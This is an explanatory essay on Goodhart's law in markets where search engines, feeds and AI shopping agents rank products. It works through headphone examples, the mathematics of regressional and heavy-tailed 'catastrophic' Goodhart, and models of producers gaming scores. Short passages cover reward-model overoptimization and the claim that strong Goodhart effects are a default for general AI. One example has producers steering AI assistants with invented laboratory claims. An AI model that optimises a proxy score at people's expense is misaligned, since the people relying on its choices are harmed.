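# Goodhart's law in markets where machines choose what people see and buy

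## Producers, machine curators and the measures they rank by

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. The idea comes from monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to exam results, crime statistics and hospital stays. It also applies to markets where software, such as a search engine, a video feed or an AI shopping assistant, ranks what people see by some score. Producers try to raise their scores, and sometimes they succeed without making their products any better for the buyer.

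### From listing to purchase

A small manufacturer sells headphones on a large online marketplace. The product's page has a title, six photographs, a price of $129 and a claim of 40 hours' battery life, and after a few months it also has hundreds of customer reviews. This page is a *listing*, and so is any article, video or profile that somebody submits for a machine to rank. The *producer* is whoever makes the listing and can change it. In this example the producer is the manufacturer, but it could also be a publisher, a video creator or a software agent working for one of them.

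A commuter who wears glasses wants headphones for the train and has about $150 to spend. She types "noise cancelling headphones" into a marketplace's search box. The software that responds, the *machine curator*, has to estimate from those three words what she needs and which listing would meet that need. Three words is about normal for a search. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) cites query logs in which the average search was 2.35 words long in 1999 and 3.08 in 2012.

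The curator has the text of each page, the price, the star rating and a record of who clicked and who bought. From these it computes a score for each listing and sorts by it. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the shopper needs. The curator has no data on how the headphones will feel after an hour against the arms of her glasses. She looks along the top row, reads two pages and buys the $129 pair. By spring she knows that the battery lasts about 25 hours and that the pads press on her glasses, but neither fact affects the score unless she returns the headphones or writes a review.

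The manufacturer watches its rank and sales. It can raise them by fitting softer pads or by adding a clear photograph of the headphones on someone with glasses. Both count as *improvement*, because the product or its description gets better for people. The manufacturer can also cram the title with every phrase shoppers are likely to type. This is *gaming*, because the score goes up although the headphones haven't changed. Most producers presumably do some of each.

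### Lists, shortlists and purchases

The commuter made the choice herself, from a list that a machine had put in order. This arrangement is old and still very common. Paid search, meaning the advertisements that search engines sell among their results, accounted for 31.5% of US online retail revenue on Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). That figure excludes sales from unpaid results. She could have scrolled to the fortieth pair, but few people scroll that far. Attention drops off fast down a page of results, as Deepak P and colleagues note, so the order strongly influences what people choose.

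Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for headphones under $150 that are comfortable to wear on the train, and it names three, with a sentence on each. She still makes the final choice, but the assistant has already excluded several hundred listings that she never saw. Producers who want to be among the three now edit their pages so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

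Assistants of this kind are now common. Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) gives a lower figure, one in five, but it counts only people who started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. On Cyber Monday, Adobe recorded 91% more visits to US shops from AI sources than a year earlier.

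A *shopping agent* is a curator that compares products for a person and may also buy one. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a minimal mock shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The agent opens a page of eight products in two rows of four, takes a screenshot and passes it to a model that can read images. The model's task is to choose a good product for a typical person who has stated no particular requirements. It gives its reasons and calls a function that puts one product in the cart. There is no written ranking formula, so the proxy is whatever in the listing influences the model's choice, and a producer has to find that out by trial.

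Purchases by agents are still rare, but estimates of their share differ widely. Manic puts it at about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business report that draws on data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter, puts it at 0.4% of online transactions, roughly 25 times as high, and 0.2% of their value. The Forter figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives an average value of $218 for agent orders and $98 for direct purchases, so 0.4% of orders should make up about 0.9% of the value. Presumably the figures cover different merchants or different weeks. All of them put the share below one percent, but it is growing from a tiny base. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season.

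According to the Huxiu report, over 80% of agent orders still went through shops' existing web pages, so producers usually need one listing that serves both human and machine readers. The report's other relevant finding for producers is that a single agent, Meta's Muse, placed 47% of the agent orders on Forter's network over 90 days. Advising and buying can be hard to separate, since Walmart also offered Muse to customers as a way to find Black Friday deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

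### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant the line as a humorous throwaway. Central banks had set targets for measures of the money supply that seemed to move predictably with the rest of the economy. Goodhart later recalled, in a passage reproduced on the blog page *goodharts law* (2018), that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

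Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argues that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are real, not flukes in the data, but that they depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. For example, five-star headphones may have served people better than three-star ones as long as nobody's sales depended on the ratings.

Most people quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, because he wrote only that a regularity tends to collapse.

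Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, formulated a similar law in the 1970s while studying public programmes. He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers. Campbell also observed that people around Chicago trusted census figures more than vote counts, although officials guarded the votes far more carefully. There was more reason to tamper with the votes because they decided jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided very little.

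### Four ways for a measure to fail

None of these formulations gives a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, supply four. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Their "regulator", the party that selects by the proxy, corresponds to the machine curator here. In the headphone market the variants look like this:

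- *Regressional*: selecting on an imperfect score also selects for the error in it. The top-rated of 500 pairs is probably good, and probably also lucky in its reviewers.
- *Extremal*: an extreme score lies outside the range in which the relationship held. Between 20 and 50 hours, longer battery life goes with better headphones, but the 150-hour pair that now comes first is too heavy to wear.
- *Causal*: the curator acts on something that accompanies quality without producing it. Good headphones tend to have long descriptions, so the marketplace demands long descriptions, and the headphones stay as they were.
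- *Adversarial*: someone with different aims works on the score. A manufacturer learns that an AI assistant favours pages with laboratory results, and cites a test that nobody ran.

Regressional error can occur without anyone behaving badly. The damage it does depends on how the errors are distributed, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses mathematically. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest of the four types to overcome, because ordinary Bayesian reasoning allows for noise. For example, a curator can discount a perfect rating from twelve reviewers more heavily than one from twelve hundred. Extremal failure is harder to predict because the relationship between the measure and the goal appears to hold across the whole range of available data.

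The causal example adapts one from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which is about language models trained against a learned score. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better.

Adversarial failure deserves the most attention in a market, because producers' income depends on the curator's choices. Deepak P and colleagues put in this class the 1990s practice of keyword stuffing, or loading web pages with popular search terms. The categories overlap, though, because an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out. The manufacturer with the invented laboratory test, for example, intervenes on the metric without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe agents whose aims the regulator has changed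 by offering a reward, so that an agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. This fits the headphone maker fairly well, since it always wanted to sell headphones and now also wants a high score from the machine that sorts them.

### What the score is supposed to stand for

All of this assumes a goal that the proxy can miss. For a curator that chooses on someone's behalf, the natural candidate is *human welfare* in a narrow sense, meaning how well the chosen item serves the person, taking into account its price, its fit to her needs, the truthfulness of its listing and any later regret. The *discrepancy* is the part of the proxy that does not reflect this welfare.

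Clicks, sales and ratings each measure part of how well a product suits a buyer. A click shows that the photograph and title made her curious. A sale shows what she believed at the checkout, and a false claim of 40 hours of battery life will sell headphones at least as well as a true claim of 25. Buyers leave ratings after using the product, but often soon after, and only some buyers leave them. An average rating also combines the opinions of people whose head shapes and needs mostly differ from hers.

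If one shop sells the headphones at $129 and another sells the identical pair at $159, the more expensive sale brings in more revenue but serves the buyer worse. The same problem affects Adobe's Cyber Monday figures, in which visits from AI sources ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits and produced 103% more revenue per visit. The assistants may have matched people to better products or talked them into something expensive, or people who consult an assistant may have mostly made up their minds to buy beforehand. Conversion and revenue would look much the same in each case.

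Asking a person what she wants helps, but *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, identifies two problems. People cannot fully state their preferences, and an AI agent can misread the ones they do state. The commuter, for example, left her glasses out of her request because she didn't know they were relevant. The difficulty grows with the number of things that matter. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about dozens of features.

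Truthfulness is the debatable item in the definition. A buyer who wrongly believes that her headphones block nearly all outside noise, and never finds out otherwise, may be satisfied, and one could argue that she has lost nothing. Counting truthfulness means treating her as worse off than she reports, which seems right if she would have bought a different pair had she known.

A good purchase can still be a poor selection if a better item at the same price was ranked 40th, so judging a curator requires comparing its selections with the alternatives. The *quality signal* is the information that a high rank or a selection gives about how well an item serves people.

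### Worse products, wasted effort and empty rankings

People who complain that a marketplace or search engine has gone bad may mean different things. Suppose ten pairs of headphones score 10, 20 and so on up to 100 for human welfare, and every shopper takes the pair at the top. The numbers below are invented, and the cases are artificially pure.

| | Average pair on sale | Pair at the top | Spending on listings, per pair sold |
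|---|---|---|---|
| Before producers adapt | 55 | 90 | $0 |
| Quality falls | 45 | 80 | $0 |
| Effort goes to waste | 55 | 90 | $5 |
| Rank stops indicating quality | 55 | 55 on average | $0 |

Quality falls when manufacturers spend less on the headphones themselves and more on whatever the curator rewards. Everybody ends up with worse headphones, but the ranking can stay perfectly informative, because the top pair is still much better than the average one.

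When every manufacturer hires the same sort of consultant and all the scores rise together, the order doesn't change and the effort is wasted. The products are no worse and the ranking is no less accurate, but someone has to pay the $5. If manufacturers pass it on, buyers pay slightly more. If they don't, they accept lower profits or do unpaid work in their own time. Deepak P and colleagues count unpaid digital labour among the downsides of link-based search.

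In the last row the headphones have not changed, but the score now tracks skill at writing listings, so choosing the top-scoring pair is no better than picking at random. *Drift* is a lasting fall in the quality signal caused by producers' adaptation. Campbell's law covers both the corrupted indicator and the distorted process in one sentence, which may be part of why people treat them as the same problem, but they call for different evidence. A laboratory that bought headphones at random every year and tested them would detect the decline in quality, but it would find nothing wrong in the last row, where shoppers lose the most on these numbers.

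## Why choosing the top score can fail even when nobody cheats

The top-scoring pair of headphones is usually worse than its score suggests, even if no manufacturer has edited a listing to please the curator. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The effect can be minor or can make the score nearly useless, depending mainly on how common very large errors in the score are.

Suppose every listing stays as it is and the curator picks by score alone. The score of a listing is

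M = G + ξ

where G is human welfare and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy. The curator observes only M.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Assume first that G and ξ are independent and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero. A pair with G = 0 is then average for the market, and the quality of a pair gives no information about the error in its score. How good should a shopper expect a pair with score m to be?

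Let k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)), where the variance measures how widely a quantity varies, and consider the remainder G − kM. The covariance of G with M is var(G), because ξ is unrelated to G. The covariance of kM with M is k × var(M), which also comes to var(G), since var(M) = var(G) + var(ξ). The two cancel, so the remainder is uncorrelated with M. Since G and M are jointly normal, it is also independent of M, and it averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

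E[G | M = m] = km = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

If both variances are 1, k is one half. A pair that scores 4 has an expected welfare of 2, and the other 2 points are luck.

The best of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The standard deviation of M is √2, or about 1.41, so the top score among 100 listings averages about 3.5, and the expected welfare of that listing is about 1.8. For 10,000 listings, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) puts the best draw at about 3.86 standard deviations above the mean. The top score then averages about 5.45, and the expected welfare is about 2.7. Only half of each gain in score is a gain in welfare, but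 a shopper still does better on average with the top of 10,000 listings than with the top of 100.

She probably won't get the best of the 10,000 pairs, though, which has a welfare of nearly 3.9. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) describes the general pattern that extreme cases on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome. Height helps in basketball, for example, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player don't play in the NBA.

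Real ratings probably contain more error than the equal-variance assumption allows. CU Boulder (2016) reported that of two products on Amazon, the one with the higher user rating performed better in objective tests only 57% of the time. With equal variances, it would do so 75% of the time. The normal model gives 57% if the correlation between rating and quality is about 0.22 instead of 0.71, which means the variance of the error is about 20 times that of quality. The top-rated of 100 pairs would then be better than only roughly 70% of the market.

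The study behind that figure, *Navigating by the stars*, covered 1,272 products in 120 categories and took its objective scores from Consumer Reports' product tests. Laboratory scores leave out some things people care about, such as how headphones fit over glasses, so part of the apparent error in user ratings may reflect real benefits to buyers. The study also found that many averages are based on too few ratings to be informative.

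### When some scores are noisier than others

Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results* describes 2,000 hypothetical medical trials, half with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and half with a standard deviation of 3. The same numbers could describe 1,000 pairs of headphones with plenty of reviews and 1,000 with only a handful. For the well-reviewed pairs k is 1/2, and for the others it is 1/(1 + 9), or 1/10. Both groups are equally good on average, but the pairs with few reviews take the top places because their scores vary more. One of these that scores 10, about the highest score on the list, has an expected welfare of only 1. If a curator multiplies each score by the right k, its top ten will almost certainly all be well-reviewed pairs.

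This correction requires the curator to know how noisy each score is. If it doesn't, a very high score is evidence of noise. In Neyman's last example, most errors have a standard deviation between 1 and 3, but a few are much larger. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8, and is lower at every higher score. A shopper who tried four pairs at random would probably find one better than the curator's best bet.

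### Heavy tails

Choosing the top score fails in Neyman's last example because mixing errors of very different sizes produces a *heavy tail*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), an online post that later grew into a paper, explains why this matters. On a bell curve, each further step from the mean is much rarer than the last. Fewer than 1% of draws that reach four standard deviations above the mean also reach five. If a listing scores 6 in the equal-variance model, a welfare of 3 with a discrepancy of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a welfare of 0 with a discrepancy of 6. Extreme scores therefore come from a mix of welfare and discrepancy, so part of each score is real quality.

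Heavy tails reverse this. Suppose both parts have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|) and a listing scores 100. A split of 0 and 100 is then about 60 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. An extreme score almost always comes mainly from one part, usually the discrepancy if it has the heavier tail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of each case for independent G and ξ. If the tail of ξ is lighter than any exponential and G has no upper limit, the expected welfare of the listings above a cut-off grows without limit as the cut-off rises. The bad case has two conditions. The first is that ξ is *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two draws have a very large sum, one of them is nearly always responsible for it. The second is that the tail of G is lighter than that of ξ by more than a factor proportional to the cut-off. Expected welfare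 then returns to the average of the whole market as the cut-off rises.

### Benign, weak and strong forms

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) classifies cases by how the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring listings changes as the curator becomes choosier. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero. In the *strong* form, it turns negative, so a higher score among these listings tends to mean a worse item. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses *benign* for cases where selection remains useful because the goal has the heavier tail. The table gives examples in which G and ξ are independent.

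| Welfare G | Discrepancy ξ | Form | Welfare of selected listings as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Benign | Keeps rising with the score |
| Normal | Normal | Weak | Keeps rising, by a fraction k of the score |
| Bounded | Exponential | Weak | Levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Strong | Rises, then falls back to the market average |

The labels are slightly misleading for a shopper, who cares about the last column. The normal case is labelled weak, although welfare keeps rising as selection gets stricter. In the exponential case, welfare eventually stops rising. For example, if welfare is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the discrepancy averages 0.1, the average welfare of the selected listings levels off at about 0.90.

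The most instructive example combines a bounded goal with a power-law discrepancy. Welfare is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the discrepancy exceeds x falls as x^(−2.5), so doubling x divides the chance by about 5.7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this exponent in their plots. The figures below follow from their model with two sizes of discrepancy, a small one with a minimum of 0.01 and a larger one with a minimum of 0.1.

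| Listings the curator keeps | Average welfare, small discrepancy (overall correlation 0.999) | Average welfare, larger discrepancy (overall correlation 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Both proxies do very well on the usual test, which is their correlation with welfare across the market. Moderate selection on either proxy works well, but stronger selection lowers welfare. This happens because no pair can have a welfare above 1, so to score 11, the best pair needs a discrepancy of at least 10 and the worst pair needs at least 11. The best pair is only about 1.3 times as likely as the worst to reach that score.

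The negative correlation has a related cause. When discrepancies follow a power law, listings that need a larger discrepancy to reach a given score tend to exceed that score by more. Fewer listings with a welfare of 0 than with a welfare of 1 score at least 2, but those that do have an average score of about 3.3, compared with about 2.7 for those with a welfare of 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for when to stop. If the overall correlation is 0.99, the curator should not be more selective than the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This seems over-cautious for the small discrepancy in the table, where the rule would have the curator stop at about 5% but welfare rises until about 1.4%. Still, stopping at 5% loses very little welfare. In the normal case, a correlation of 0.71 was enough to choose the single best of 10,000, so the shape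 of the errors can matter more than the correlation.

### How bad it can get

With independent errors, the average welfare of the selected listings can never be lower than that of a random pick. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. Among listings with the same discrepancy x, only those with welfare of at least m − x reach a cut-off of m. The cut-off therefore removes the worst members of the group, which can only raise the group's average welfare or leave it unchanged. This holds for every x, so it holds overall.

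A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that "catastrophic" is a strange word for ending up where you started. The reply was that the starting point can be bad. This seems right for a marketplace with a lot of junk, where a random pair of headphones may not work at all.

The protection disappears if G and ξ are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of welfare, but has a heavier tail for worse items. As the curator becomes choosier, the expected welfare of its selection falls without limit, because the worst items are the most prone to extreme errors and so get the highest scores. In a shop, this could happen if good headphones came from established brands with thousands of reviews, while the worst pairs were new and had only three reviews each.

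Dependence between welfare and the error in the score can also do damage when every tail is light. Suppose welfare has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4, independently. A pair that scores 10 then has an expected welfare of 2. Now remove the error completely for every pair whose welfare is above 1 or below −1. Before the change, excellent pairs were as likely as mediocre ones to have their scores raised by a large error. Now only mediocre pairs can be, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from one of them, and its expected welfare falls to about 0.6. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, say that expected welfare goes to 0 as the score rises. It actually goes to 1, but it is bounded either way, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising without limit.

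A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called the independence assumption implausible, because people choose a proxy that works in ordinary conditions and it then fails in unusual ones, so its errors are nothing like random noise. According to the post itself, real cases violate the assumption. Independence is probably best treated as a baseline that shows how much can go wrong from luck alone.

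### Extreme scores in a real market

A heavy-tailed discrepancy in a market means that a few listings have enormous scores for reasons that have little to do with quality. For example, sales of a pair of headphones might rise two-hundredfold after an actor wears them in a popular series. If a shop ranks by battery hours per dollar, mistyping a price of $129 as $1.29 makes the score a hundred times higher. Scores that reinforce themselves are especially suspect, as when a high rank brings more sales, which then raise the rank further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that such feedback loops may generate power laws.

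They also simulated a recommender system with feedback, in which users' tastes drift towards what the system has already shown them. The measure used to choose among versions of the system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the version with the highest measure scored 986. The model is extremely simple, and they don't present it as compelling evidence that real systems behave this way.

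Star ratings, unlike sales figures, have a maximum of five. Any score in a finite catalogue is also bounded, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorems about limits apply only approximately. The problem matters in practice only if selection is strong enough to reach the scores at which expected welfare falls. In a category of 500 headphones, the top scorer in the power-law example has an expected welfare of about 0.97 with the small discrepancy and 0.70 with the larger one. A shop of that size could ignore the small discrepancy but not the larger one. When welfare itself follows a power law, it may start to fall only under much stronger selection. In one such case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that welfare kept rising until selection reached about one in four million.

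There is little evidence about curators built on language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which learn from human judgements to score text. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings were harder to classify. This suggests light-tailed errors, though a sample of this size provides little information about one-in-a-million texts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had nevertheless found that optimising too strongly for such scores made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this discrepancy arises because error and quality are not independent.

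Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for such systems, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. They acknowledge that the underlying results cover only specific families of distributions. The argument seems weaker for headphones, since a shop can at least ask buyers a year later whether they are happy.

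Most curators combine several measures, which helps less than one might hope. If four measures have independent errors of equal size, averaging them halves the typical error. But if one measure has heavy-tailed errors, the average has equally heavy tails. If a television appearance adds 40 points to one measure, the average still rises by 10, which may be enough to win. The median would hardly move, but it also fails if the appearance raises clicks, sales and links together.

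A curator can also cap how much each measure contributes. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback when the goal itself has a heavy tail. Their example is a trading program whose capped rewards give it no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Capped scores would similarly keep a bookshop from distinguishing the rare book that a reader will remember for life from one that is merely good.

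## How producers split effort between quality and gaming

The formula M = G + ξ treats welfare (G) and discrepancy (ξ) as fixed, but producers can raise their scores (M) by working on either one. How a headphone maker divides its effort depends mostly on how much each kind of work costs and how much it raises the score.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its opening example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Who is right depends on whether the tasks are *substitutes*, meaning that doing more of one makes the other harder, or *complements*, meaning that doing more of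 one makes the other easier. Tasks that share the same working hours are normally substitutes.

Suppose a curator's score counts battery life, b, but not comfort, f. Each unit of battery life earns the maker r through the score. Each unit of comfort still earns the maker 1, because satisfied buyers tell their friends. The total cost is b²/2 + f²/2 + sbf, where s is positive if the two features are substitutes in production, negative if they are complements and zero if their costs are separate. The maker improves each feature until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so b + sf = r and f + sb = 1.

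| How the tasks interact | Battery and comfort at r = 1 | Battery and comfort at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (s = ½) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2 and 0 |
| Separate costs (s = 0) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Complements (s = −½) | 2 and 2 | 3.33 and 2.67 |

With substitutes, doubling the reward for battery life ends all work on comfort. With separate costs, comfort stays where it was.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a measurable task less if it competes for effort with an important task that nobody can measure. In the extreme case, where effort is fully interchangeable between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder could hurry at the expense of courtesy and attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily write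 into a contract. Bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can monitor its quality.

A machine curator can't really pay a fixed wage. Any ranking rewards something, unless the order is random.

### When the score counts gaming too

Comfort added nothing to the score, whereas successful gaming adds to it just as quality does. Let the score be q + g, where q is quality and g is gaming, and let each point of score earn the maker r. Quality costs q² and gaming costs g²/4, so gaming is the cheaper of the two. The maker's profit is

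r(q + g) − q² − g²/4.

Another unit of quality costs 2q and another unit of gaming costs g/2. The producer increases each until the next unit costs r, which gives q = r/2 and g = 2r. Both rise with the stakes because both add to the score and doing more of one doesn't make the other more costly. Gaming makes up four fifths of the score whatever the stakes.

Now suppose each unit of gaming lowers the buyer's welfare by 0.5, perhaps because she reads a misleading page and then has to return the headphones. Her welfare is q − 0.5g = r/2 − r = −r/2. At r = 2, the headphones have a quality of 1 and a score of 5, and her welfare is −1. At r = 4, quality doubles to 2 and the score to 10, but her welfare falls to −2. Inspecting only the headphones would therefore miss the harm to the buyer.

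The result depends on how much gaming harms the buyer. If each unit does less than 0.25 of harm, her welfare rises with the stakes. Doubling the cost of gaming to g²/2 would halve the amount of gaming and bring her welfare back to zero, without changing quality. If the same two engineers had to do both jobs, quality could also fall, as comfort did in the first table.

Every maker in this example has the same costs and so games the ranking by the same amount. This leaves buyers worse off, but the ranking is as informative as it would be without gaming.

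### Muddled information

Rankings lose information when some producers are better at gaming than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes producers by two traits. The *natural action*, η (eta), is the score a producer would have if nothing depended on the score. In the simplest case, this equals quality. *Gaming ability*, γ (gamma), could reflect a bigger marketing budget, a cleverer consultant or fewer scruples.

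Raising the score by b points above η costs a producer b²/(2γ) and earns it rb. It stops where b = rγ, so

score = η + rγ.

If η and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of the score with quality is 1 and the variance of the score is 1 + r², so the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + r²). It falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0.71 at r = 1 and 0.32 at r = 3. If both traits are also normally distributed, the top-scoring of 100 pairs of headphones has an expected quality of about 2.5 standard deviations above average at r = 0, 1.8 at r = 1 and 0.8 at r = 3, even though the quality of the 100 pairs does not change with r.

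The score carries less information about quality and more about gaming ability. At r = 3, its correlation with γ is 0.95. An admissions office might welcome some of this, since a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses, but a shopper has little use for a ranking based on how well sellers market their products.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a follow-up by the same two economists, stresses that the loss comes from differences in gaming rather than from gaming itself. The average γ does not affect the correlation, which would stay at 1 whatever the stakes if all producers had the same γ. So an optimisation service that every seller can afford may damage a ranking less than one that only a few can afford, although sellers would waste more money on it in total.

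The stakes, r, go up when more sales depend on the score or when the score becomes easier to manipulate. They can also go up when someone else starts using the score. Frankel and Kartik point out that letting more observers see the same behaviour can make it less informative to those who were already watching. A marketplace's star ratings might therefore become less reliable for its own shoppers once outside shopping agents start using them.

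### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name *strategic classification*, in which people know the rule that will judge them and adjust to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and "Contestant" then changes his data if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. In the paper's example, a school knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits children by the number of books at home, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

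Suppose the school wants families who own more than 100 books. A place is worth $500 to any family and a book costs $10, so each family is willing to buy up to 50 books to get in. If the school sets its cut-off at 100, every family that already had more than 50 gets in. If it anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 150, only families that already had more than 100 get in, which are the ones it wanted.

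The correction forces a family with 110 books, which belongs in the school, to spend $400 on 40 more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this kind of expense the *social burden* and proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases it. The correction also works only if every family pays the same price for books. If some can borrow them from an uncle with a bookshop, the school's information becomes unreliable again, and no cut-off will sort the families properly.

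Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy by Contestant's original data, so every change counts as gaming. Much of the later work does the same, as *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) notes. This assumption is too pessimistic for a marketplace, where a maker may respond to a demanding score by fitting a better battery.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a score can draw out the effort that the evaluator wants. In one of their examples, a review site ranks restaurants by their reviews and by how many people visit. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour in the kitchen adds 2 points to each measure, while an hour on either trick adds 3 points to one measure only. A site that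 ranks by reviews alone will get fake reviews, because they add more points per hour than cooking does. If the site adds the two measures, an hour of cooking earns 4 points, which is more than the 3 from an hour of cheating.

The sum stops working if the tricks become good enough. If each trick earns 5 points an hour, half an hour on each adds 2.5 points to each measure, which is more than an hour of cooking adds to either. Then no score that rises with reviews and visits can make cooking the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a score can bring about the desired effort only if the producer can't do better on the measured features by spending that effort on something else. They also show that if any sensible rule works, a simple weighted sum does too. Both results matter for language-model curators because cheap automated writing makes it easier to shift effort from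 quality to tricks.

Stricter standards can sometimes lead to more improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people choose between manipulation, improvement and doing nothing. Improvement takes more effort, but it tends to raise the score further. Somebody just below the threshold can pass it by manipulation, while somebody further down has to improve. An institution that expects gaming therefore sets a higher threshold and gets more improvement, even if it cares only about accepting the right people. This depends on improvement being able to raise the score further than manipulation can. It wouldn't work on a seller who can claim any battery life, because that seller can pass any threshold without improving the battery.

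### Clickbait and quality

So far gaming and quality have been separate uses of a producer's effort. They become linked if people leave when the gaming gets too annoying. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator chooses an amount of quality and an amount of clickbait, and both raise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Clickbait raises engagement with less effort, but users dislike it and refuse any item that is worse for them than leaving. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user will accept.

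In a simple version, the value a user gets from an item is 1 + quality − clickbait, and engagement is quality + clickbait. A creator who wants more engagement starts with clickbait because it takes little effort. At one unit of clickbait and no quality, the user is indifferent between staying and leaving. Beyond that point, the creator has to add a unit of quality with each unit of clickbait to keep the user. The most engaging items therefore contain the most clickbait and the most quality. For example, a video that took months to make gets a lurid thumbnail because the video is good enough that viewers put up with the thumbnail.

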